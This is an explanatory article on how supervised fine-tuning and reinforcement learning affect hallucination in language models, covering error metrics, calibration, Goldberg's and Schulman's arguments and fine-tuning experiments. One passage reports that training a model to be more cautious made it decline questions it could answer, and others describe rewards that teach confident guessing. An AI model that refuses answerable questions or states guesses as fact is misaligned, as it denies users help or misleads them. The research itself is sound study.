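# Reinforcement learning and the factual reliability of language models, measured against careful people

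## What factual reliability means and how language models are trained

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible token (a word or a piece of a word) is to come next in a text. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Their answers read equally well whether or not they are true. Researchers call it a hallucination when a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact.

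A language model is factually reliable to the extent that readers can trust its statements without checking them. This depends on how many facts it has learned correctly and on how it responds when it lacks one. A careful person who lacks a fact admits it or looks it up. Researchers disagree about whether models can learn to do the same, and about what training would teach them. One influential argument holds that imitating other people's answers teaches a model to guess, and that only reinforcement learning, in which developers score the model's own answers, can teach it to rely on what it has learned and admit what it hasn't. Testing this argument requires a way to measure reliability and an outline of how training works.

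### Right, wrong and abstained

A model can respond to a question with a single correct answer in three ways. It can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain by declining to answer or replying "I don't know". *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces OpenAI's SimpleQA test, which is built around these outcomes. An answer that contradicts the reference answer counts as wrong even if the model hedges. For example, if a bridge opened in 1932, the reply "1931, but I'm not certain" is wrong.

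Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. Together with the abstention rate, they add up to 100%. The wrong-when-not-right rate excludes the questions that the model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

Two hypothetical models get the same 100 questions. Each answers 50 correctly. Model A answers the other 50 incorrectly, while Model B answers 10 incorrectly and abstains on 40.

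| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Abstention rate | 0% | 40% |
| Error rate | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong-when-not-right rate | 100% (50 of 50) | 20% (10 of 50) |
| Share wrong among attempted questions | 50% (50 of 100) | 17% (10 of 60) |
| Net score (right minus wrong, per 100 questions) | 0 | 40 |

A league table based on accuracy would rank the two models level, although a user of Model A meets five times as many falsehoods.

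Several of these measures are called the "hallucination rate". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the phrase for the error rate over all questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall from the firm Artificial Analysis, uses it for the wrong-when-not-right rate, counting partly correct answers as not right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) keeps that definition. *KGHaluBench* (2026) divides by the attempted questions alone for one of its two hallucination rates. Under these three definitions, Model B's hallucination rate would be 10%, 20% and 17% respectively.

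The choice of base can even reverse a ranking. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, Model C gets 90 right, gets 9 wrong and leaves 1 unanswered, while Model D gets 10 right, gets 18 wrong and leaves 72 unanswered. D has the lower wrong-when-not-right rate, at 20% against C's 90%, but it gives twice as many wrong answers because there are far more questions it doesn't get right. The wrong-when-not-right rate isolates how often a model answers wrongly, rather than not at all, when it doesn't give the right answer. The error rate is a better guide to how much false information reaches a reader, and it is also the natural figure to compare with a person's.

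These rates all depend on the questions as well as the model. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four sample answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. An error rate on such questions is weak evidence of how often the same model errs in everyday use.

### Confidence and consistency

To become Model B, Model A would have to withhold 40 of its 50 wrong answers and none of its right ones, which requires some internal signal that separates the two. Researchers usually test for such a signal by measuring calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model is correct on three in four of the answers it gives with 75% confidence. If a model gives 200 answers with 90% confidence and only 120 are right, its accuracy on them is 60% and it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

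Wei and colleagues measure calibration in two ways. In the first, they ask the model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage. In the second, they ask the same question 100 times and treat the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence. If the model answers "1932" 70 times, its implied confidence is 70%. If the model is well calibrated, its most common answer should be right for about 70% of the questions with that confidence.

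A model can be well calibrated without being very accurate. If it is right half the time and claims 50% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the reader tell the right answers from the wrong ones. A model that knows very little can also be a good judge of its limits. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can reply "I don't know" to a question in that language, whereas a model that knows a little Māori has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

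Asking the same question several times also shows how consistent a model is. Most chatbots choose each token partly at random, so their answers can vary. Suppose two models each score 80% on average. The first is always right on 80 questions out of 100 and always wrong on the other 20. The second has an independent 80% chance of being right each time it answers any question. If a tester asks every question five times, the first model is right all five times on 80% of them. The second is right all five times on only about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power), though it is right at least once on almost all of them. Counting a question as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds would therefore overstate the second model's reliability, because a user normally asks once and cannot tell whether that answer is correct.

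Inconsistent answers to the same question are a useful sign that a model may be wrong. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all of them wrong. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that a model is right, because it may repeat a popular misconception in the same form every time.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

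Many real questions call for answers of several paragraphs, which are rarely all right or all wrong. *FActScore* (Min and colleagues, 2023) therefore scores each piece of information separately. A grader splits the answer into "atomic facts", which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, defines as short statements containing a single piece of information. The grader then checks each one against a reference source, and the score is the share that the source supports. A trivial date counts as much as the central point of the answer. *FActScore* also warns that a model can raise its score by writing less, since the method ignores claims the model should have made but didn't.

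A claim-level rate sounds much more reassuring than the answer-level rate that goes with it. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent of one another, then the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of containing at least one error. The chance is about 5% for 5 claims and about 63% for 100. Keeping it to 1% for 20 claims would require a claim-level error rate of about 0.05%, or one claim in 2,000.

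The assumption of independence is doubtful. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of chatbots answering questions from documents, reports that hallucinations tend to cluster. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) examined systems that answer legal questions from retrieved texts. They also found signs that errors concentrate in some answers, although most of the flawed answers contained only one bad claim. Clustering lowers the share of answers that contain an error. If 100 answers contain 20 claims each and 1% of the 2,000 claims are wrong, the 20 errors could all be in one answer or be spread across 20, so between 1% and 20% of the answers would be flawed. The formula's 18% is near the top of that range and is best read as a cautious estimate.

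The two kinds of rate often appear side by side. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which accompanied the model's release, uses "hallucination rate" in one passage to mean the share of claims that are faulty and in another to mean the share of questions answered wrongly. It separately counts responses that contain at least one major error. We also can't safely infer how a model will perform on long answers from how it performs on short questions. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on single facts will also do well on a long answer containing many of them.

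### Answering from memory and answering from documents

In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory alone. Jackson and colleagues use this kind of test, giving the model no search tool or supporting text and telling it to answer only if confident. In an open-book test, the model can search the web or consult documents. OpenAI tests its models with web browsing on and off, because ChatGPT has browsing on by default but much outside software calls the models without it.

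When a model can consult documents, its search may return the wrong passage, or it may misread the right one. What counts as an error also changes, since an answer may contradict its sources or add something true that they do not mention. Das and colleagues count both as hallucinations in their main figures, and report a stricter set of figures for contradictions alone. A fair comparison with people has to give them the same access to documents, because people perform very differently when they can look things up than when they work from memory.

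### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Developers train a model in stages, the longest of which is pretraining. The model receives trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code, and predicts the next token at every position. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model learns grammar, style and many facts this way. However, as OpenAI points out, the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model learns what people tend to write, which overlaps largely but unevenly with the truth.

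A model fresh from pretraining continues text, and does not reliably answer questions. Asked who designed a certain bridge, it might carry on with a list of further questions about bridges. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this. Developers collect prompts together with good answers, which people or other models have written, and train the model to reproduce them. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, writes the quantity that this stage minimises as

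−Σₜ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎),

where *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* of the example answer, *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the answer before it, and π is the probability that the model assigns. The rule is the same as in pretraining, applied to a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. At no point does it ask what the model would have answered by itself.

### Reinforcement learning

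In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes the answers and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of the online RLHF Book, describes the basic cycle as sampling several answers to each question, shifting the model toward the good ones, and repeating.

Suppose the model is asked five times when the bridge from the earlier example opened, and it answers "1932", "1932", "1931", "1928" and "I don't know". A grader that awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else gives scores of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. The algorithm subtracts this average from each score, leaving +0.6 for both correct answers and −0.4 for each of the others. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive difference more probable and answers with a negative difference less probable,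 in proportion to the size of the difference. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm of this type. In its original form, it also divides the differences by the spread of scores within the group.

If all five answers are right, or all five are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so developers often select questions that the model gets right some of the time. RL works on answers the model already produces. If "1932" had never come up among the samples, no score could have made it more likely, whereas SFT could have supplied the date directly.

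What RL teaches depends on the score:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Its prediction serves as the score, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the model as it stood before RL.
- An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is correct, for instance whether a sum comes out right or a program passes its tests. Lambert discusses it under the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
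- A factuality reward depends on whether the statements in an answer are true, and often on whether the model admitted ignorance. It can rank "I don't know" above "1928", which the grader in the bridge example did not do, and such differences in scoring affect how readily a model guesses. OpenAI used a related reward for GPT-5 when it set the model impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

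Like RLHF, direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from pairs of better and worse answers, but it needs no separate reward model and doesn't require the model to generate new answers during training. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both probabilities against those from a fixed copy of the starting model. Whoever chooses the pairs decides what "better" means, so the same procedure can train for pleasant style or for truth.

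The standard recipe in 2022 was SFT, then training a reward model, then RL. According to Lambert, developers have since added stages, varied their order, and put much of the added compute into training with verifiable rewards. His intuition is that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining and that the later stages mainly draw it out, though he leaves open whether RL on a very large scale also teaches new abilities. If this intuition holds for facts, the later stages can add little to the facts a model knows, and they affect reliability mostly by changing whether the model states what it has learned, makes something up, or abstains.

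## The argument that imitation teaches models to guess

If the later stages of training mostly affect what a model does with facts it has already learned, the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning (RL) matters for reliability. John Schulman (2023), a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an April talk at the University of California, Berkeley, that supervised fine-tuning cannot prevent hallucination by itself and that RL can help. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) restated the argument the same month in his essay *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. He drew the stronger conclusion that developers who want truthful answers from a model's memory have to use RL.

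The idea had already appeared elsewhere. When OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT, it warned that supervised training "misleads the model", because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows and the demonstrator may know different things. Leo Gao's essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* had made a similar argument in December 2021. Behaviour cloning is the older name for training a system to copy demonstrations, and SFT is one form of it.

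### Schulman's account of hallucination

The technology news site The Decoder reports that Schulman sorted hallucinations into two kinds. In the first, the model continues a pattern by failing to express uncertainty, accepting a false premise in the question, or building on a mistake it made a few lines earlier. In the second, it guesses wrong.

Schulman pictured a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a web of facts picked up from the training text. Fine-tuning teaches the model a function that operates on this graph and turns the results into words. Suppose the fine-tuning data include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph already contains that fact, the model learns only to output the answer it has stored. Now suppose the data also include a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, which the pretraining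 text never mentioned. The demonstrated answer, "Solo", is true, but the graph doesn't contain it. On Schulman's account, the model learns from this example to answer whether or not its graph contains the fact.

Schulman's remedy had two parts. The first was to include demonstrations that express doubt, challenge a premise or admit an error, so that the model learns how to do these things. The second was to use RL to teach it when to do them, which imitation won't do. This approach relies on the model being able to estimate whether it knows an answer, and language models seem able to do so, at least for simple questions. Schulman did not present the problem as solved. Long answers mix true and false statements, and OpenAI's reward model at the time did not measure how much better or more accurate one answer was than another.

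### Goldberg's three arguments

Goldberg had wondered for some time why RL should beat learning from demonstrations. The first reason he considers is the diversity of language. People can express the same answer in many ways, but SFT pushes the model toward the demonstrator's exact words and penalises equally good phrasings that the model could already produce. RL reinforces any wording that scores well. Goldberg finds this argument intuitive but not convincing, since supervised learning works very well in practice and RL is difficult to run.

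His second argument is that demonstrations show the model only correct answers, whereas a grader can also tell it that an answer is wrong. This difference matters a lot in learning theory, because a careless or hostile teacher who chooses all the examples can leave out the ones that would correct a mistaken rule. A teacher who illustrates "even numbers" with 4, 8 and 12 lets the pupil conclude that the rule is "multiples of four". A pupil who can suggest that 6 doesn't belong, and be told that it does, will find the error. Goldberg thinks this is part of the case for RL, provided the teacher's replies are truthful. The argument applies to all kinds of learning and isn't specific to hallucination.

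The core argument does, and it applies to only one use of a language model. When a user supplies a text and asks for a summary, the answer should come from that text. When a user asks for a story, invention is welcome. Goldberg's concern is with knowledge-seeking questions, such as the common causes of flu, which the model has to answer truthfully from memory or decline. His reasoning about them has four premises:

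1. A model has knowledge that its trainers cannot see.
2. Demonstrations therefore ignore that knowledge, and some of them contain answers the model doesn't know.
3. A model that imitates an answer it doesn't know either memorises that one answer, which helps little with other questions, or learns the general habit of making answers up.
4. Scoring the model's own answers doesn't instil this habit, because invented answers are usually wrong and score badly in the long run.

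Goldberg concludes that pure supervised training cannot produce truthful answers to such questions and that RL is required. He writes that the argument "provably holds", but the essay contains no formal proof, and each premise can be disputed.

### Can trainers find out what a model knows?

The first premise was already doubtful when Goldberg wrote. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters from the AI company Anthropic. They asked a model the same trivia question 30 times and compared its replies with an answer key. A model that was right 20 times counted as knowing the answer to a degree of two thirds. Anyone with an answer key and enough computing power can do the same.

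The researchers also tested whether the model could tell if its own answers were right. In one set of tests, they had it answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability the model gave to "true" is called P(True). With a few worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general. Showing the model several of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped further on short questions. Without worked examples, P(True) tended to sit near 50% and was poorly calibrated.

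In another set of tests, they trained the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, a probability they call P(IK), for "I know". The training labels came from the 30 samples. They assessed the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer receives a higher score than one it can't. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On new trivia questions the largest model reached 0.86. The same predictor, trained only on trivia, reached 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on writing short programs, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. Its probabilities on unfamiliar tasks were often poorly calibrated, usually too low.

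Documents also changed the predictor's estimates. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model's estimated chance of answering correctly was 18%. Placing a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the estimate to 78%, although the training had included no such articles.

A model could achieve these results by learning which questions are hard for everyone, without any access to its own knowledge. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors for two models of equal size that had learned from different text. On the questions that only the first model got right, its average P(IK) was 46%, against 41% for the second. On the questions that only the second got right, its average was 48%, against 41% for the first. Each model's confidence therefore depends partly on what that model knows, but the differences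 are only five and seven percentage points, so much of the signal could be general difficulty.

Later research has tried to isolate the self-knowledge. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put a trivia question to a model and asked it separately, in a fresh conversation, whether it knew the answer. They scored the match with a measure from psychology:

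*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions on which the model says it knows the answer. The false alarm rate is the same share for questions it answers wrongly. The function Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A *d*′ of 0 means that the model's "yes" carries no information, and 2.5 is close to perfect. The two middle columns below are calculated from the accuracy and response rates that Park and colleagues report.

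| Model | Accuracy | Says it knows, when right | Says it knows, when wrong | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before extra training | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after extra training | 51% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

The three commercial models, which newer ones have since replaced, knew most of the answers but were poor at recognising which ones they didn't know. Gemini 3 Flash said it knew the answer to 88% of the questions it got wrong. The last row shows that a small model can learn to judge this somewhat better than the commercial models, despite knowing far less. To check that the model had not just learned to recognise familiar-looking questions, Park and colleagues first taught it fictional facts and then trained its self-knowledge on ordinary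 trivia. Its judgement of whether it knew the fictional facts improved too.

There is also evidence from inside the models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Lindsey and colleagues, who observed that the mechanism for recognising a person or thing appears to operate separately from those that retrieve facts about it. Such a model could recognise a name and treat this as a sign that it can answer, even when it has no facts to retrieve. Recognition would then give the model a real but fallible signal of its own knowledge, which is consistent with the results in the table.

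So trainers can find out what a model knows, at least for short questions with an answer key. This undermines the first premise. It also gives some support to the fourth, because rewards can teach a model to abstain when it should only if something in the model distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't.

### Matching demonstrations to the model

Once trainers can measure a model's knowledge, they can write demonstrations that match it. They can sample the model's answers to each question, then use the true answer as the demonstration where the model is usually right and "I don't know" where it usually isn't. Fine-tuning on these examples is still ordinary imitation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites an experiment of this type by Cheng and colleagues, who built a separate refusal dataset for each model and found that the models learned to acknowledge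 gaps in their knowledge.

Goldberg considered teaching abstention by demonstration and thought it hard "because we do not know what the model knows or not". Without that information, trainers can only attach "I don't know" to certain kinds of question, such as all questions about people, which he rightly calls a weak proxy. Measuring what the model knows removes most of this difficulty for short trivia questions, but it helps less with a long answer, where the model may know 15 of the 20 facts involved. These measurements also go out of date, because fine-tuning changes the model and may make some facts harder to recall. Trainers still have to decide whether answering a question correctly 12 times out of 30 counts as knowing the answer.

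The second premise thus describes how developers usually collect demonstrations, and they could collect them differently. The argument counts against SFT on answers written without reference to the model, not against imitation in general.

### What a model learns from answers it does not know

The third premise sounds odd at first. As one reader asked below Goldberg's essay, how can a true answer teach a model to lie? Gao's essay offers the clearest reply. Let *x* be the demonstrator's reply and *h* a piece of information that the demonstrator has and the model lacks. A model that imitates as well as it can will give each reply the probability

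P(*x*) = Σₕ P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*).

Sampling a reply from this distribution is equivalent to picking a value of *h* at random, weighted by the model's own beliefs, and then replying as if the model had observed that value, so the model copies the demonstrator's confidence without having the observation that justified it.

Suppose that demonstrators always know when a bridge opened and always reply with the year, while the model has narrowed the date to 1931, 1932 or 1933 and considers them equally likely. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each year a probability of one third and "I don't know" a probability of zero, for an expected loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. If the model moves half of its probability to "I don't know", each year falls to one sixth and the loss rises to ln 6, or about 1.79. Training therefore pushes the model away from saying "I don't know", and the best possible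 imitator names a wrong year two times out of three. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the reader sees only one confident date, not the probabilities behind it.

Adding demonstrators who sometimes say "I don't know" doesn't fix this, because the model will learn to say it about as often as they do, on the kinds of question they find hard. Gao points out that a model that knows more than its demonstrators learns to ask for information it doesn't need, while one that is worse than they are at mental arithmetic will use a calculator too rarely.

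Several readers of Goldberg's essay doubted that the argument applies when developers adjust all of a model's weights. One understood Schulman to be describing small-scale fine-tuning, in which only the last few layers change and the stored facts stay the same. If every weight can change, this reader argued, the model simply learns the new fact, much as it does in pretraining. Another noted that training on the Han Solo example raises the probability of "Solo" the next time someone asks, which is what the trainers want, and questioned why adjusting only the last layers would leave the stored facts untouched.

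The readers are right that the model may memorise the answer to the trained question, and Goldberg's third premise already allows for this. He is worried about all the other questions. A single adjustment can both store "Solo" and make the model more inclined to answer any film question with a title. Changing all the weights makes it easier to store the answer but does nothing obvious to prevent the guessing. The comparison with pretraining isn't reassuring either, because Gao regards pretraining as behaviour cloning in which the model imitates millions of writers who knew things it doesn't. He cites the hallucinations of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as the result. Experiments are needed to find out how much a given round of fine-tuning stores answers and how much it encourages guessing.

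The third premise also leaves out the possibility that a model learns a general method from the answers it imitates. One reader mentioned a case in which fine-tuning had reportedly improved a model's arithmetic. A model that imitates correct sums it couldn't previously do may learn a method that works on new sums, rather than memorizing those examples or learning to guess. No comparable method gives the opening date of an unfamiliar bridge, so the premise is most plausible for arbitrary facts, which a model either has or hasn't picked up.

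### Copying another model's answers

In early 2023, many developers were fine-tuning publicly available models on answers written by OpenAI's models. Alpaca was a well-known example. Schulman and Goldberg both expected this practice to teach models to guess as well, because the teacher model and the student model have learned different facts.

A teacher might know the answers to 80 of 100 questions and abstain on the other 20, while its student knows the answers to 50, of which 45 are among the teacher's 80. If the student trains on the teacher's replies, it learns to imitate 35 answers it doesn't know and to abstain on 5 questions it could have answered. Both numbers would be the same even if the teacher were perfectly honest. Schulman predicted that small models trained this way would learn to follow instructions and also hallucinate more often.

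Goldberg proposed grading the student against the reference answers instead of training it to copy them. The student would write its own answer, and a second model, trained to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, would compare it with the reference. He thought models could already make such comparisons fairly reliably, which would remove the need for slow and expensive human graders. The same reference answers and automatic grader would also be enough to build demonstrations matched to the student.

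### What scoring the model's own answers requires

The fourth premise depends on conditions that Schulman, Goldberg and Gao all acknowledge to some extent. Since RL can reinforce only what a model already produces, Goldberg suggests some supervised training on "I don't know" replies first. Like Schulman, he proposes combining imitation with RL.

The scoring also has to discourage guessing. Gao argues that RL favours calibration because an overconfident or underconfident system gets less reward, but this holds only if the reward depends on confidence in the right way. Goldberg would give correct answers a high score, abstentions a fairly low one and wrong answers a strongly negative one, and he warns that this is "not easy to get right". Badly chosen penalties may teach the model to abstain too often or to guess.

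Above all, the grader has to recognise a false answer. OpenAI said in its ChatGPT announcement that there was "currently no source of truth" during RL training, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, described RLHF as a chain of approximations to what developers want, each of which can widen the gap between the goal and the result. People who compare answers without checking them will reward whatever sounds right. A reader of Goldberg's essay pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which models trained with SFT alone hallucinated less than those also trained with RLHF.

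RL may also disturb the signal it is supposed to use. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's probabilities were badly calibrated after RLHF, which they attributed to RL's tendency to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Spreading the probabilities out again by a fixed amount largely repaired the calibration on three tests, so the information was still there. But the researchers caution that more intensive RL might do damage that no such adjustment could undo.

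The fourth premise is therefore true of only some rewards. Unlike imitation alone, scoring a model's own answers lets trainers discourage made-up answers, but the rewards they choose may not do so.

### What counts as reinforcement learning

Goldberg's claim that RL is necessary depends heavily on how he defines RL, which he does in an aside. He notes that many researchers define it by technical features, such as how the algorithm works out which parts of an answer deserve credit for the score. For his essay, he counts any method that uses an external scoring function as RL, "regardless of its mechanics". Several methods that matter here are RL under one definition but not the other.

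Demonstrations matched to a model are one such case. The final step is pure imitation, but the trainers chose what the model should imitate by sampling its own answers and scoring them against a key. Park and colleagues' extra training is another. They create variants of the model by adding small random changes to its weights, then give each variant 2 points for a correct answer it labelled as known, 0 for a wrong answer it labelled as known, and 1 for any answer it labelled as unknown, whether correct or wrong. The next version of the model is an average of the variants, with more weight given to those that scored higher. Goldberg's definition covers this, yet Park and colleagues call it an evolution strategy and use RL as a separate baseline.

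On-policy distillation is harder to classify. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model provides feedback, usually the probability it assigns to each token. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses it alongside behaviour cloning within the theory of imitation learning, though the student learns from its own attempts.

| Method | Who writes the answers used in training | Source of the score | RL on Goldberg's definition | RL on a narrower definition |
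|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | People | None | No | No |
| SFT on demonstrations matched to the model | People or a program, after sampling the model | Answer key | Yes, read literally | No |
| DPO on the model's own answers | The model | Preference between two answers | Yes | Usually not |
| Evolution strategy | Altered copies of the model | Answer key | Yes | Usually not |
| On-policy distillation | The model | Teacher model | Arguably | Disputed |
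| GRPO with a factuality reward | The model | Grader | Yes | Yes |

On the broad definition, the claim that RL is necessary means that developers must somehow check what the model itself produces. That is hard to dispute, since developers can't learn which facts a particular model lacks by studying the people who write its demonstrations. But there may be exceptions. Developers can use P(True) to filter out doubtful answers without further training, and they could decide which demonstrations should read "I don't know" by checking how well the model's own samples agree, without an external answer key.

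The argument gives good reason to think that SFT is insufficient for truthful recall when the answers are written without regard to what the model knows, and that training has to include some feedback about what the model knows. It doesn't show that this feedback must be a reward, or that a reward will work better than demonstrations well matched to the model's knowledge, so it doesn't establish that RL is necessary on the narrow definition.

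## Whether supervised fine-tuning makes models invent facts

Goldberg's third premise is that imitating unknown answers teaches a model to make things up. Since 2024, several groups have tested this by fine-tuning a model on a chosen mix of facts known and unknown to the model, then testing it on questions left out of the training data. They agree that training on unknown facts can make a model less reliable, but disagree about why.

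One explanation is learned guessing, in which the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer. This should cause errors mainly on questions the model could never answer. The other explanation is interference, in which storing new facts disturbs old ones, so the errors should appear mainly on questions the model used to get right.

### Training on facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the experiment on which much of the later work builds. They took a model from Google's PaLM 2 family and asked it short factual questions, each one many times with different worked examples in the prompt. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

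- **Highly known:** the model's top answer is right every time.
- **Maybe known:** the top answer is right with some prompts and wrong with others.
- **Weakly known:** the top answer is never right, but the right one sometimes appears when the model picks its tokens partly at random.
- **Unknown:** the right answer never appears.

Next they fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions and answers, varying the share of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Stopping early did little harm because the model had not yet learned most of the unknown facts. With longer training it did learn them, and its tendency to answer other questions wrongly rose roughly in line with the number it had learned.

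A version trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of highly known test questions correctly when training stopped early, but only 55.8% when training continued until it had learned its examples. The original model had answered all of these questions correctly, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the errors.

Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to guess, since there is no obvious reason why learning new facts of one kind would overwrite facts of another. But in a footnote they left open the possibility that the model had forgotten facts instead.

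### What unfamiliar examples teach

A more direct test of learned guessing comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that when a training question is unfamiliar, nothing in the model connects it to the right answer. The model can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. They call the result an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

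*P*ᵤₙ𝒻 = argmin over *P* of Σ ℒ(*P*, *s*ᵢ),

where the sum covers only the unfamiliar examples, *s*ᵢ is the answer or reward attached to example *i*, and ℒ is the training loss. *P* is a single distribution of replies that doesn't depend on the question. In SFT, the best choice of *P* is simply the mix of answers attached to the unfamiliar examples. If the hypothesis is right, changing those answers and nothing else should change what the model says whenever it is ignorant.

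Kang and colleagues first tested this on multiple-choice exam questions, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They trained one model on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. They trained another on a set in which the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved toward giving all four letters equal probability, while the second moved toward an even split between B and C.

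They then turned to trivia questions, measuring familiarity by how many of 12 sampled answers the original model got wrong. They trained three models:

| Answers attached to the training questions | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the true answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
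| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | A mixture of answers and "I don't know", whatever the familiarity |

The third model, the important control, was trained on as many "I don't know" answers as the second, but it abstained no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. A model learns when to say "I don't know" only if its training examples give that answer to the questions that are unfamiliar to it.

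RL produced the same pattern. Two reward functions each gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but the first gave −3 for abstaining and the second gave 0. On a question with four options, a random guess earns an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. Accordingly, the model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions under the first reward and to abstain under the second. In both SFT and RL, the target answers or rewards that trainers assign to unfamiliar examples determine what the model does when it lacks an answer.

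Unfamiliar training examples can also mislead reward models. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were true. When all the unfamiliar examples in the training data were true answers, the reward model learned to rate unfamiliar answers as true in general. This matters for RL on long texts, where a reward model often scores the output. After SFT, about 47% of the facts in the biographies the model wrote were true. RL raised this to 53% with a reward model trained on another model's answers, and to 64% with one trained on the same base model's answers, which tended to be false when the subject was unfamiliar.

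These experiments are good evidence that models learn to guess, at least for the one 7-billion-parameter model tested. They are weaker evidence about questions to which a model half knows the answer, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. They also weren't designed to test whether fine-tuning had damaged what the model already knew.

### Interference with stored facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier experiment on Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. They trained the models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested them on other highly known facts.

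In the smallest model, accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs (passes through the training data), as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. The two larger models ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained on known facts alone. Those versions showed no such decline, even though their training also rewarded an answer to every question.

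The models lost more accuracy on facts they knew less securely. The larger models lost 18 to 19 points on maybe-known facts. Weakly known facts were an exception. The smallest model got about 14% of them right after training on the mixture, but only 4% to 5% after training on highly known facts alone, so leaving out unknown facts has some downside.

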